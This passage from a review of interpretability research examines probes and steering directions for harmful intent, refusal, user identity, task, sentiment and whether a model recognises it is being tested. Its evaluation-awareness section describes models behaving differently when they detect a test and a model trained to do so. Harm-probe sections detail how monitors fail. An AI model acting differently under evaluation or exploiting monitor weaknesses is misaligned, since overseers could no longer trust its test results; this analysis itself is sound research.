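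Even a 1% false-positive rate would be too high for many uses. Suppose 1,000 messages in a million are harmful. A filter that catches 79.7% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 797 harmful messages but also flag 9,990 harmless ones. Methods with similar AUROCs can also catch very different shares of harmful requests. The simpler method of subtracting averages had an AUROC of 0.975 but caught only 70.6%. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same prompts and caught 30.4%.

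### Recognising harm and refusing

Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so a direction that picks out such requests might reflect the coming refusal rather than a judgement of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities by examining harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused.

At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's internal states for harmful requests it accepted were closer to those for other harmful requests, and its states for harmless requests it refused were closer to those for other harmless requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. The grouping by harmfulness is some evidence that the states reflect more than wording, since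 harmless requests that a model refuses probably tend to sound alarming.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No" without steering. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

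The harmfulness direction produced a refusal in one setting and "Certainly" in the other, so it must do more than promote particular words. The refusal direction may be more closely tied to wording. When a reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing, the researchers replied that the direction mostly triggers words that models use when they refuse.

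Recognition and refusal can also be told apart within a single exchange. In an example from *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. One probe scored the request 0.998 for harm. Another scored the upcoming reply only 0.069 for being unsafe, and the model declined the request.

In Llorente-Saguer's altered models, which no longer refuse, the direction's AUROC was within 0.01 of its value in the ordinary chat versions. In the versions without chat training, it was between 0.970 and 0.987. The direction therefore doesn't depend on the model's tendency to refuse, but a direction that tracked alarming words rather than intent would give the same results.

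### Probes that respond to phrasing

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers trained to detect harmful prompts from a chat model's activations did much worse on new datasets. The classifiers used the last token's activations at the last layer of seven models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their accuracy was above 98% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. But when they were trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two other collections, they caught at most 30.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests and 43.4% of AdvBench's, and in one case caught none.

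A classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes when trained and tested on the same dataset, with accuracy usually above 95%. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar, so that a request for bomb-making instructions became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the requests in XSTest that sound alarming but are harmless.

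When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless rewrites, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on the phrasing typical of harmful requests. This is plausible, but the improvement alone is weak evidence for it, because a probe that classifies any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would give the same result. The failures on new datasets suggest that some probes do this. Rephrasing the harmful originals in the same way would have provided a control.

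The rewrites were sometimes odd English because GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb". An ordinary collection of harmless requests contains few such sentences, so the probes had little chance to learn that they are harmless. Even so, a probe that flags most of these harmless rewrites has clearly not isolated harm.

### Whether the findings conflict

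Llorente-Saguer measured ranking, while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off. Scores can rank requests perfectly even when the cut-off is useless. If the harmful requests in a new dataset score 5 and 4 and the harmless ones score 2 and 1, the AUROC is 1, but a cut-off of 6 misses every harmful request. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in real data. Cut-offs that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

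A misplaced cut-off can't explain all of Wang and colleagues' results, because a probe whose only fault was its cut-off would normally still flag a larger share of harmful requests than of harmless ones. In 9 of their 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests in HarmBench than of the ordinary instructions in Dolly. With Llama 3.1 70B and the ForbiddenQuestions training set, it flagged 0.5% of HarmBench and 5.4% of Dolly. In such cases, the probe had probably failed to rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

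The training texts probably explain this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a probe can separate the two largely by detecting questions. A probe that does this will miss harmful requests phrased as instructions, as most in AdvBench and HarmBench are. This shortcut was not available in Llorente-Saguer's study, because AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mainly of instructions.

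Llorente-Saguer also deleted final punctuation before recording any activations, because it offered a second shortcut. Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so checking for final punctuation was enough for an AUROC above 0.99. Wang and colleagues report no such step, but full stops do not explain why their probes flagged harmless rewrites, because HarmBench prompts have no final punctuation and the probes still flagged 64% to 79% of the rewritten ones.

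The choice of layer seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues tested probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models, and the probes detected between 23% and 46% of AdvBench prompts. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four model families, AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onwards.

Both sets of results can therefore be correct. A probe fitted to well-matched collections ranks new harmful requests well, while one fitted to badly matched collections may mostly learn their differences in style. But Llorente-Saguer's scores don't show that the direction tracks harm, because the study has no word-counting baseline.

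Those scores also suggest that style contributed. The direction separated HarmBench's harmful requests from XSTest's harmless ones better than from Alpaca's (AUROC 0.979 against 0.961). XSTest should have been harder, since its harmless requests contain alarming words, but many of them are short questions, which are easy to tell from HarmBench's instructions.

### The same words or the same topic

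A fairer test uses alarming words in both harmful and harmless requests. XSTest also includes harmful requests that match its harmless ones, such as a question about killing a person to match the one about killing a process. Tsatsos trained probes on four models without chat training, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on kinds of requests left out of the probes' training. For comparison, Tsatsos also trained classifiers that saw only the text. The best of these used short sequences of letters.

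Tsatsos then tested the same methods on OR-Bench, whose harmless requests also sound harmful. Li and colleagues used different probes to run a similar comparison on an outside dataset. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

| Test | Probes | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, new kinds of request | 0.88–0.93 | 0.73 |
| OR-Bench, after training on XSTest | 0.67–0.84 | 0.64 |
| Li and colleagues' outside dataset | 0.87–0.89 | 0.61 |

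The probes did better than the text-only classifiers in every test, so the activations provide some information beyond the wording. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the dataset. On OR-Bench, it also varied by model, at 0.20 in the largest but only 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B. At their default cut-off, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless requests, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were responding partly to how harmful a request sounds.

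Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, matched topics as well. Language models generated pairs of requests on the same subject, one asking for help with a harmful action and the other with legitimate work, and Schwarz reviewed every pair. Schwarz adapted Llorente-Saguer's probes and fitted them on AdvBench and Alpaca in five models. Their AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 when the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from XSTest. On 70 matched pairs, it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860.

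Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. But topic affected the scores so much that no single cut-off worked well. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 when they are about malware, but 5 and 4 when they are about locks. A cut-off low enough to catch the harmful request about locks would also block the harmless one about malware. With the original cut-offs, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Its false-alarm rate on XSTest had been low, so good results on XSTest don't guarantee that a probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic.

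Schwarz distinguishes the text of a request from the sender's actual intent and from circumstances such as whether the sender has permission. If two people with different intentions send the same prompt, the model computes the same activations for both, so a probe can at best detect the harm that the request expresses.

### What a failed probe leaves open

If phrasing is enough to separate the training groups, a probe may learn to separate them without using information about harm that the same activations contain. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about what their probes used, but not evidence that the models lacked this information. In three models, Schwarz trained new probes directly on matched pairs, and these recovered the distinction that the original probes had largely missed.

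Wang and colleagues also asked three of their models directly whether requests were harmful. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the requests in each of four datasets. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to detect it. The models received no labelled examples, so they can't have learned the quirks of particular training sets as the probes did. But they could still have relied on alarming words, because they were asked only about the original requests. Asking about the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

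Asking a model to classify a request can also change a probe's results. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on collections of harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on collections not used in training. In some runs, they followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it. In Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction to choose between "malicious" and "benign" raised AUROC by 0.038 on average, and one to choose between the meaningless labels A and B raised it by 0.036. Adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean instead had almost no effect.

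The instruction changed Gemma 4 12B's internal representations more than these averages suggest. Without it, the direction that marked harmful requests varied between datasets, and probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sources left out of their training. With it, the directions aligned and the AUROC rose to 0.93. Probes on Llama and Qwen already reached 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. Gemma may therefore form a shared variable for harmful requests mainly when its task calls for one. David and Fomin do not claim that this variable represents harmfulness, and their results are also consistent with some broader property that the datasets share.

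### Two directions at the same layer

Even for one model and one layer, the direction depends on how researchers read the activations. In the four ordinary chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared directions fitted to the highest value of each activation across the prompt with directions fitted to the activations at the last token before the reply. The two were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.29). Changing the fitting method from subtracting averages to optimising the ranking had turned the direction by only about 9 degrees.

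Two directions this far apart can both separate the groups. Suppose harmful requests raise two activations by 6 and 1 when each is measured at its highest value across the tokens, and by 1 and 7 when measured at the last token. The directions (6, 1) and (1, 7) are 72 degrees apart, but harmful requests score higher along both directions with either measurement. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, each direction also separated the groups well on the activations used to fit the other, with average AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.940.

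Refusal may account for part of the angle. Zhao and colleagues found that activations just before the reply reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so a direction fitted there may combine harm with refusal. Taking the highest value in each dimension across tokens introduces another difference, because those values can come from different tokens. For example, the activations (5, 1) and (2, 4) give (5, 4), which neither token has. A direction fitted to such combinations may be useful for detection without matching anything that later layers use.

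Llorente-Saguer also removed the last-token direction from the recorded activations and fitted new probes. AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 at the last token but changed by at most 0.02 when the probes used the highest values. Llorente-Saguer takes this as evidence that the information about harm is concentrated along a different direction in each reading.

The fall at the last token is weak evidence that the information was concentrated, because a large fall is likely even if the information had been spread over many activations. Removing the difference between the two groups' averages makes them equal, so no new direction can give the groups different average scores on the texts used for fitting. The other reading did not change, which shows that harmful requests are just as easy to detect by another route after one direction is removed.

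Calling any one direction in a model "the" direction for harmful intent is therefore misleading. A description has to specify the layer, the tokens, how they are combined and the texts used for fitting. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions vary less.

We can't tell whether a direction still works after further training just from the angle by which it turned. Tsatsos found that further training turned the direction by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the old probes on XSTest fell by no more than 0.011 and sometimes rose. In Llorente-Saguer's smaller Gemma 3 model, chat training turned the direction by 73 degrees. The old direction still had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with 75.1% for a newly fitted one.

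Llorente-Saguer changed only recorded activations, not those of a running model. The evidence that models use a harmfulness direction comes instead from Zhao and colleagues, whose steering changed the models' answers about whether a request could cause harm.

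## Do chatbots represent the context of a conversation?

A good reply to the message about the deleted files should account for the earlier loss that "again" implies. Models carry some background forward. Claude's activations on a description of an anniversary party depended on whether the user had earlier said the marriage was going well, and small transformers track the hidden state of the process that generates their text. But "context" is too broad for a single probe to capture. Researchers have studied three parts of it: the task that the text sets, the person or viewpoint involved, and the kind of situation.

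The causal evidence that chatbots represent context is strongest for the task, at least when the prompt contains worked examples. Intervening on directions linked to the person changes what models recommend, but those directions may encode topics rather than people. Nearly all the evidence that models represent the situation comes from probes.

### The task

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it continues with "Yellow", although the prompt never says that the task is to name a colour. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model condenses the examples into one set of activations, which they call a task vector. The test has three steps:

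1. Give the model the examples followed by a different item, such as "Plum →", and record the activations at the last arrow in a middle layer.
2. Give the model only "Corn →", without any examples.
3. At the same layer, replace the activations at the arrow with the recorded ones and let the remaining layers finish.

The recorded activations come from a prompt that doesn't mention corn, so they can't already contain the answer "Yellow". Hendel and colleagues tried this on seven open models with 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. The models kept about 80% to 90% of their usual accuracy, compared with 10% to 20% when they had neither the examples nor the recorded activations.

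In a second experiment, the examples stayed in the prompt but the inserted vector came from a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from "-ing" examples, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers therefore rely much more on the activations at the arrow than on the examples themselves. Dormant pathways are less of a concern here than with a fitted direction, because an ordinary prompt produces the inserted activations.

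Todd and colleagues (2024) traced the task to particular attention heads. As *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) explains, they ran models on prompts with uninformative examples, replaced one head's output with its average from proper prompts, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer. The sum of the most effective heads' outputs is called a "function vector". Adding this vector to the activations can make a model perform the task without examples and, according to *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), even in the middle of natural text.

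A model may represent its current task only when the representation is needed. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from different tokens and found that they tended to work only when they came from the colons just before an answer. The method also failed to transfer tasks in the Gemma 3 models. Like the emotion vectors in Claude, these vectors seem to be more local than persistent.

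Sometimes the examples so far fit more than one task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that transformers can represent uncertainty about the task as a weighted average of task vectors. When the researchers replaced the weights with random ones, the outputs moved toward the predictions for the new mixture of tasks. In one experiment, the gap between output and prediction fell from 0.23 to 0.06, on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities. When they assigned the vectors to the wrong tasks, the gap was 0.14 to 0.20. This is better evidence than most steering results because the theory predicted the new output in detail, not just the direction of the change.

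But chatbot users rarely give worked examples. Choo and colleagues trained probes to identify what a request requires when it comes without examples. The probes predicted whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three predictions right for 92.5% to 94.8% of new requests.

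The probes' advantage on requests with misleading words varied between the three labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for changes to the world was 97% accurate, compared with 79% for the best text-only classifier. For outside information the figures were 73% and 65%, and for processing they were 67% and 56%. The 97% is partly due to Choo and colleagues defining the label by the request's explicit verb. "Find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user means to book one. A probe could therefore do well by recognising verbs in context, without representing what the user wants.

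When Choo and colleagues gave the same models four examples and asked them to classify the requests, the models got all three labels right only 54% to 69% of the time. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned the labels from 1,600 examples. Choo and colleagues did not change any activations, so for plain requests the evidence shows only that the labels can be decoded from activations.

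### The user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user's age, gender, education and wealth in the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. Language models wrote 13,900 conversations, each meant to reflect one attribute of an imagined user. The researchers appended a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and trained logistic probes on the activations at its last token. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations held back from training.

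The appended sentence prompts the model to work out the attribute, which it might not do in an ordinary conversation. But a second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's message with nothing appended, still reached 91% to 96%.

A more serious problem is that the probes may be detecting only vocabulary. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on short sequences from the text of the same conversations. It reached 92% to 98% accuracy, and none of Chen and colleagues' probes clearly beat it. Chen and colleagues had argued that the probes were not just picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, but this argument is weak if the text alone is enough to predict the attribute. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user, because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute.

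Chen and colleagues also used the probes to steer the model. For each attribute, they asked it 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and steered it toward opposite groups. They then had GPT-4 match the two replies to the groups. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions with the second set of probes and 80% to 93% with the first, although the first set had been slightly better at reading the attributes. Some of the steering changed more than tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model normally mentioned direct flights, but when steered toward a poorer user, it replied that there were none.

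As with Kwon's probe, reliance remains untested, because Chen and colleagues added directions but did not remove any.

The researchers built the probes into a chat interface that displayed the model's estimates and let users change them. Nineteen people tried it, and after six turns the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. This is weak evidence because the participants were so alike. All had degrees, at least 17 were in the "adult" age group, and 11 were women. A display that always showed an adult woman with a college education would have been right at least 82% of the time.

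One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display showed that the model had classified him as female. If the model used a mistaken estimate of the user's gender, we would expect the reading to be wrong about him but agree with the reply. The mistake also fits Harding's requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent. However, words in the conversation that suggest a woman could have produced both the reading and the dress suggestions.

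### Stereotypes and stated identity

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes on introductions in which a user either states an attribute or says nothing about it. They then applied the probes to conversations that only hint at the attribute, through foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups.

In conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. Even after a user had stated their gender, topics stereotypically associated with another gender led the Llama probe to misclassify it up to 38.6% of the time. Yet when users asked directly about an attribute, as in "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2%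 of answers.

The probes were not trained on words like "miso soup", so they can't have memorised them. But they may have detected an association between words rather than a belief about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues appended the same kind of sentence as Chen and colleagues, so they took the reading when the model was about to name a group. After a conversation about miso soup, "Asian" is a likely next word whether or not the model has a variable for the user's race.

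After steering toward the identity a user had stated, the model rated the right group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, despite the stereotypes. Steering toward "no information" mostly failed, and replies to indirect questions even mentioned the stereotyped group more often. The "no information" examples were bare greetings, so that direction may represent the absence of an introduction rather than uncertainty about the user.

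Yan, Wu and Le came closer to testing reliance in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 50 sets of conversations matched by topic, with and without cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, a celebration of African American culture. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. In five open models, cues associated with Black users and with children always changed the recommendations, while cues associated with White users never changed them significantly.

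The researchers measured how far the cues moved the activations in the layers that affected the answer most. This distance correlated with the change in recommendations, at up to 0.87. On its own, the correlation is weak evidence about identity, because a larger change in influential activations, whatever its cause, should usually produce a larger change in output.

Their ablation tests are more informative. In Mistral-7B, reducing the gender direction lowered the share of films with stereotyped gender associations by 0.169, or nearly one film in a list of five, and hardly affected the share associated with race. In Qwen3-8B, reducing the race direction lowered the share associated with race by 0.128 in one set of conversations, while reducing a random direction had almost no effect. Most of the 18 combinations of model and attributes did not show this selectivity. The targeted share fell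 significantly in seven, and the share for the other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those.

The strongest interventions also did more than ablate the direction. For the Qwen result, Yan and colleagues subtracted five times the score along the direction, which left minus four times the original score and pushed the model strongly the other way. The result still shows that the direction affects the recommendations, but it probably exaggerates how much they depend on it.

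It is also unclear whether the direction represents a person. A mention of Kwanzaa is evidence about the user, but it is also a topic, and a model that only continued the topic would recommend related films. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these two explanations. One way to try would be to have the user say that a neighbour celebrates Kwanzaa.

### A viewpoint to imitate

Sometimes the relevant person is someone whose views the model has to express, rather than the user. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three open models to write from the perspective of different US lawmakers. They fitted probes on the outputs of attention heads to predict each lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of how liberal or conservative they are. The most predictive heads were mostly in the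 middle layers.

They then asked the models to write as various news outlets. Without further training, the same probes predicted measures of the outlets' political slant. This is a demanding held-out test because newspapers and lawmakers have different names and jobs, so a probe that had memorised facts about individual politicians would fail. The probes must rely on something the two groups share, and political slant is the obvious candidate. They might also rely on a simpler association, such as which names tend to appear near "Republican". Training a probe on fixed word vectors would help check this.

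Steering the same heads made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative. The variable is therefore supported by both a transfer test and causal evidence, and few of the user probes have both. But it concerns a viewpoint that the prompt explicitly requests, so the evidence doesn't show that a chatbot works out the politics of the person it is talking to.

### Test or real use

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test results are misleading. This problem has already affected research on Claude, whose released version often recognises the blackmail scenario as a test. Researchers have therefore looked for a variable that separates tests from real use, usually by comparing activations on standard test questions with activations on messages from users. This comparison is confounded by format, because many test questions list four lettered options, which people seldom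 do when they want help.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its format by having a language model rewrite users' requests as test questions. Devbunova trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one in the standard way, on test questions and ordinary requests of similar length, and the other on all four combinations of purpose and format. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

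| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in their usual format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational lines from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as test questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe clearly detected the test format. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone without that format had almost no effect, so the probe was not just responding to formality.

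The second probe may not be detecting a variable that tracks the purpose of a prompt. Its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it could succeed by recognising each source. The conversational lines were the opening turns of dialogues in a test called MuTual, and such lines give a reader little reason to suspect a test. The probe's perfect accuracy on them suggests that it learned what MuTual dialogues sound like. Testing it on sources left out of its training would help to show whether it did.

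The direction a probe finds depends on the wording around the tasks, even when the tasks are identical. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting real use, which gave 36 directions for each model. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. With different framings, the average cosine was 0.37.

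The choice of framings also affected conclusions about model size. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models distinguish tests from real use more clearly. In four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that the clarity of this distinction correlated positively with size for 21 of the 36 directions and negatively for 15, with correlations ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Changing only the wording that suggested real use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. A researcher who uses only one pair of framings could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the pair.

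Noël also examined the 400 prompts on which the earlier studies had scored their directions. The test prompts were multiple-choice questions and the others were real requests, so a word-counting classifier could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël then randomly chose which prompt in each training pair counted as positive, which produced directions with no consistent meaning. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores that one earlier study had published for the same models. The scores are thus poor evidence that models have a variable for whether they are being tested, though Noël does not claim that they lack one.

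Even when the training prompts are carefully matched, differences in format can still affect the results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched for task, style and length. But it tested the direction on datasets that included both real chats and school mathematics problems, so a difference in scores between those could come from the format.

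There is some causal evidence, but it comes from an unusual model. Devbunova describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently during tests and then found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. This shows that a network can use such a variable if its training encourages this. To show the same for an ordinary chatbot, researchers would have to remove a direction that had passed the format tests and find that the chatbot stopped behaving differently during tests.

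### High stakes

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to flag high-stakes conversations. The model already computes these activations when it writes a reply, so the probes need little extra compute, and the study combines them with monitoring methods that need more. A probe used for monitoring only has to be accurate. It could be accurate partly because it recognises medical or legal vocabulary, and its accuracy would not show whether the same information affects how careful the model's replies are.

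A better test would use pairs of messages that differ in their stakes but not in their topic, such as the two Tylenol messages that Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude, which differed only in the dose. If a probe for high stakes, trained on other subjects, separated such pairs, it would have to be detecting more than the topic. Patching the probe's direction between the two messages could then show whether the warning in the reply depends on that direction.

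## How far can these variables be separated from the text?

The table lists six ways to test a probe or a direction on new material, ordered from the smallest change to the largest. Passing each test rules out one simple explanation but leaves others possible.

| What changes | What success rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Memorised phrases | Other words with similar meanings |
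| Topic | Vocabulary tied to one subject | General words of praise and complaint |
| Style | Dependence on one tone or format | The valence of single words |
| Language | Dependence on particular words | Translations that the model treats alike |
| Medium | Dependence on words in the input | Words that the model supplies itself, such as "smile" for a face |
| Model | An accident of one network's training | A quirk of the material, which every model receives |

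Sentiment and intent both pass the first test to some extent. Directions derived from template reviews reversed some answers about real critics' sentences, and Kwon's probe detected intent in unseen phrasings. The evidence on new topics and styles is most detailed for sentiment.

### One event in eight styles

Du, Shi and colleagues, in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o invent everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, and give each a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o then wrote up each outcome in eight styles, four defined by tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four by audience (specialists, the general public, children and peers). The 221 events with all 16 texts gave 3,536 texts in total. For the version in which the restaurant handles the change badly, GPT-4o wrote of an "inadequately communicated"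 notice in the formal text, and wrote that the restaurant "didn't tell everyone well" in the text for children.

The researchers ran the texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each event and style, they subtracted the activations for the bad outcome from those for the good one:

Δ = h⁺ − h⁻

Both texts describe the same event in the same style, so much of what they have in common cancels. Adding up the differences for 155 events and scaling the sum to length 1 gave a shared sentiment direction, B. Every difference then splits into a part along B and a remainder R:

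Δ = (Δ·B)B + R

Because R is at right angles to B, Pythagoras' theorem applies:

‖Δ‖² = (Δ·B)² + ‖R‖²

On 33 new events, the difference averaged over the four tones, or over the four audiences, pointed in almost the same direction as B, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. But B accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of individual differences. In Llama, with activations averaged over all tokens, the share was 18.8%, so removing B shortens a difference by only about 10% (√(1 − 0.188) ≈ 0.90).

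Averaging explains how both findings can be true. The part along B is similar in every difference, so it survives averaging, while the remainders point in various directions and largely cancel. If the remainders of n differences were unrelated, the average would have a cosine with B of

√(0.188 / (0.188 + 0.812/n))

The calculated cosine is 0.43 for a single difference, 0.94 for an average of 33 and 0.98 for an average of 132 (33 events in four tones each). The measured value for tones in Llama, 0.962, lies between the last two, as expected if the four versions of an event deviate from the common part in similar ways. A cosine this high therefore shows that the differences between good and bad versions have a common part, but that part may still be small in any one text.

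The remainder reflects content as well as sentiment, since a clear notice and a confusing one differ in both. It also depends partly on style. Du and colleagues matched each remainder to the style with the most similar average, and their accuracy exceeded a demanding threshold from shuffled labels by 5 to 36 percentage points. Vocabulary could explain some of this, because formal and casual writers use different words to complain.

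### Removing and adding a tone

The average remainders for the four tones differ along at most three directions. Du and colleagues found these directions using the training events and removed them from the differences for the test events. A combined measure of how clearly the tones differed fell to between 46% and 54% of its original value. For audiences, the same procedure left 54% to 64%. Removing three random directions left the measure almost unchanged, and removing three directions fitted to shuffled labels left 97% to 99% of it. So the dependence on style recurs in new events. But the researchers edited recorded activations, not those of a running model, so the result does not show that the models use this dependence.

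In a causal test, researchers asked Llama to describe an event in one tone and steered it toward another. GPT-4o compared the results with unsteered text and with text steered in random or wrong directions. It judged the correctly steered text closer to the target tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons, and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 93.6%. In 150 of 152 texts, the event still had the good or bad outcome requested. The direction from formal to casual also correctly ordered 18 of 20 pairs of sentences written by a person, without refitting.

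These results say less about sentiment than they seem to, because the steering directions did not come from the remainders. An activation can be thought of as a sum:

h = event + sentiment + tone + (sentiment in that tone)

The last term is whatever is particular to a combination of tone and sentiment, such as formal complaints. Subtracting the bad version from the good one cancels the event and the tone, leaving sentiment and the last term. For steering, the researchers instead averaged the good and bad versions and compared tones, which cancels sentiment and the last term and leaves the tone. Steering would work just as well if the last term were zero. The steering result shows that tone can change without turning a good outcome into a bad one, though the prompt also stated the outcome, which would have helped to preserve it. The vector added to steer the model was also large, at about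 78% of an activation vector's typical length in a Llama model with 4,096 activations per token.

### Other languages

A direction that was fitted on English and works in another language can't depend on particular English words. It may still depend on individual words, because a multilingual model can give "terrible" and its Dutch translation similar activations. A bilingual dictionary of word sentiment would therefore pass this test too.

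Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026), in *Lost in Activations*, recorded neuron activations on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian sentences in XLM-R, a small multilingual network, after further training on English sentences with emotion labels. About 15% of the neurons sensitive to emotion responded to the same emotion in all four languages, 35% responded in only one, and the rest responded weakly. The single-language neurons included 111 for Arabic and 98 for Japanese, but only 13 for Slovenian. Shared neurons were common for fear and joy but less so for love.

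The 15% depends on a strict rule, which counted a neuron as shared only if its activation exceeded a fixed level in every language. Across all the neurons, the average activations for an emotion were much more alike, with correlations of 0.77 between Arabic and Dutch and 0.94 between Dutch and Slovenian. But these are again averages over many texts, which can agree far better than single texts do. The network was also poor at its task, scoring 0.35 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It may share few neurons across languages because it detects emotion poorly in every language other than English. Singh and colleagues did not change any activations, so they can't say which neurons the classifier relies on.

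Steering experiments provide causal evidence, but their results are uneven. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) derived sentiment directions from lists of positive and negative words and tested them on three models in 11 languages. Gemma-3 wrote mostly neutral text without steering and mostly positive or negative text with it, but the other two models responded differently. A direction derived from a multilingual word list may have used words from the language being tested, so its success in that language is weak evidence that it transfers across languages.

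*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) fitted a direction in one language and used it to steer text generation in another. Across 408 comparisons, steering raised the rate of the intended kind of figurative language from 12.1% to 20.4% on average. The gains varied with both languages, and for Bengali they ranged from 4.4 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, a direction from another language worked better than one from the target language itself. The study tested figurative style rather than sentiment, but it shows that a direction can transfer reliably between languages and still have a modest effect.

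For emotions, *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that steering changed the emotion a model perceived to the intended one, usually with a success rate above 85%. Steering worked especially well in French, German and Italian, but some emotions were harder to steer in Hindi. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instead transferred a vector for the task of recognising emotions. This vector improved performance in new languages without worked examples, but a model could share that task across languages and still represent anger separately in each.

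### From stories to faces

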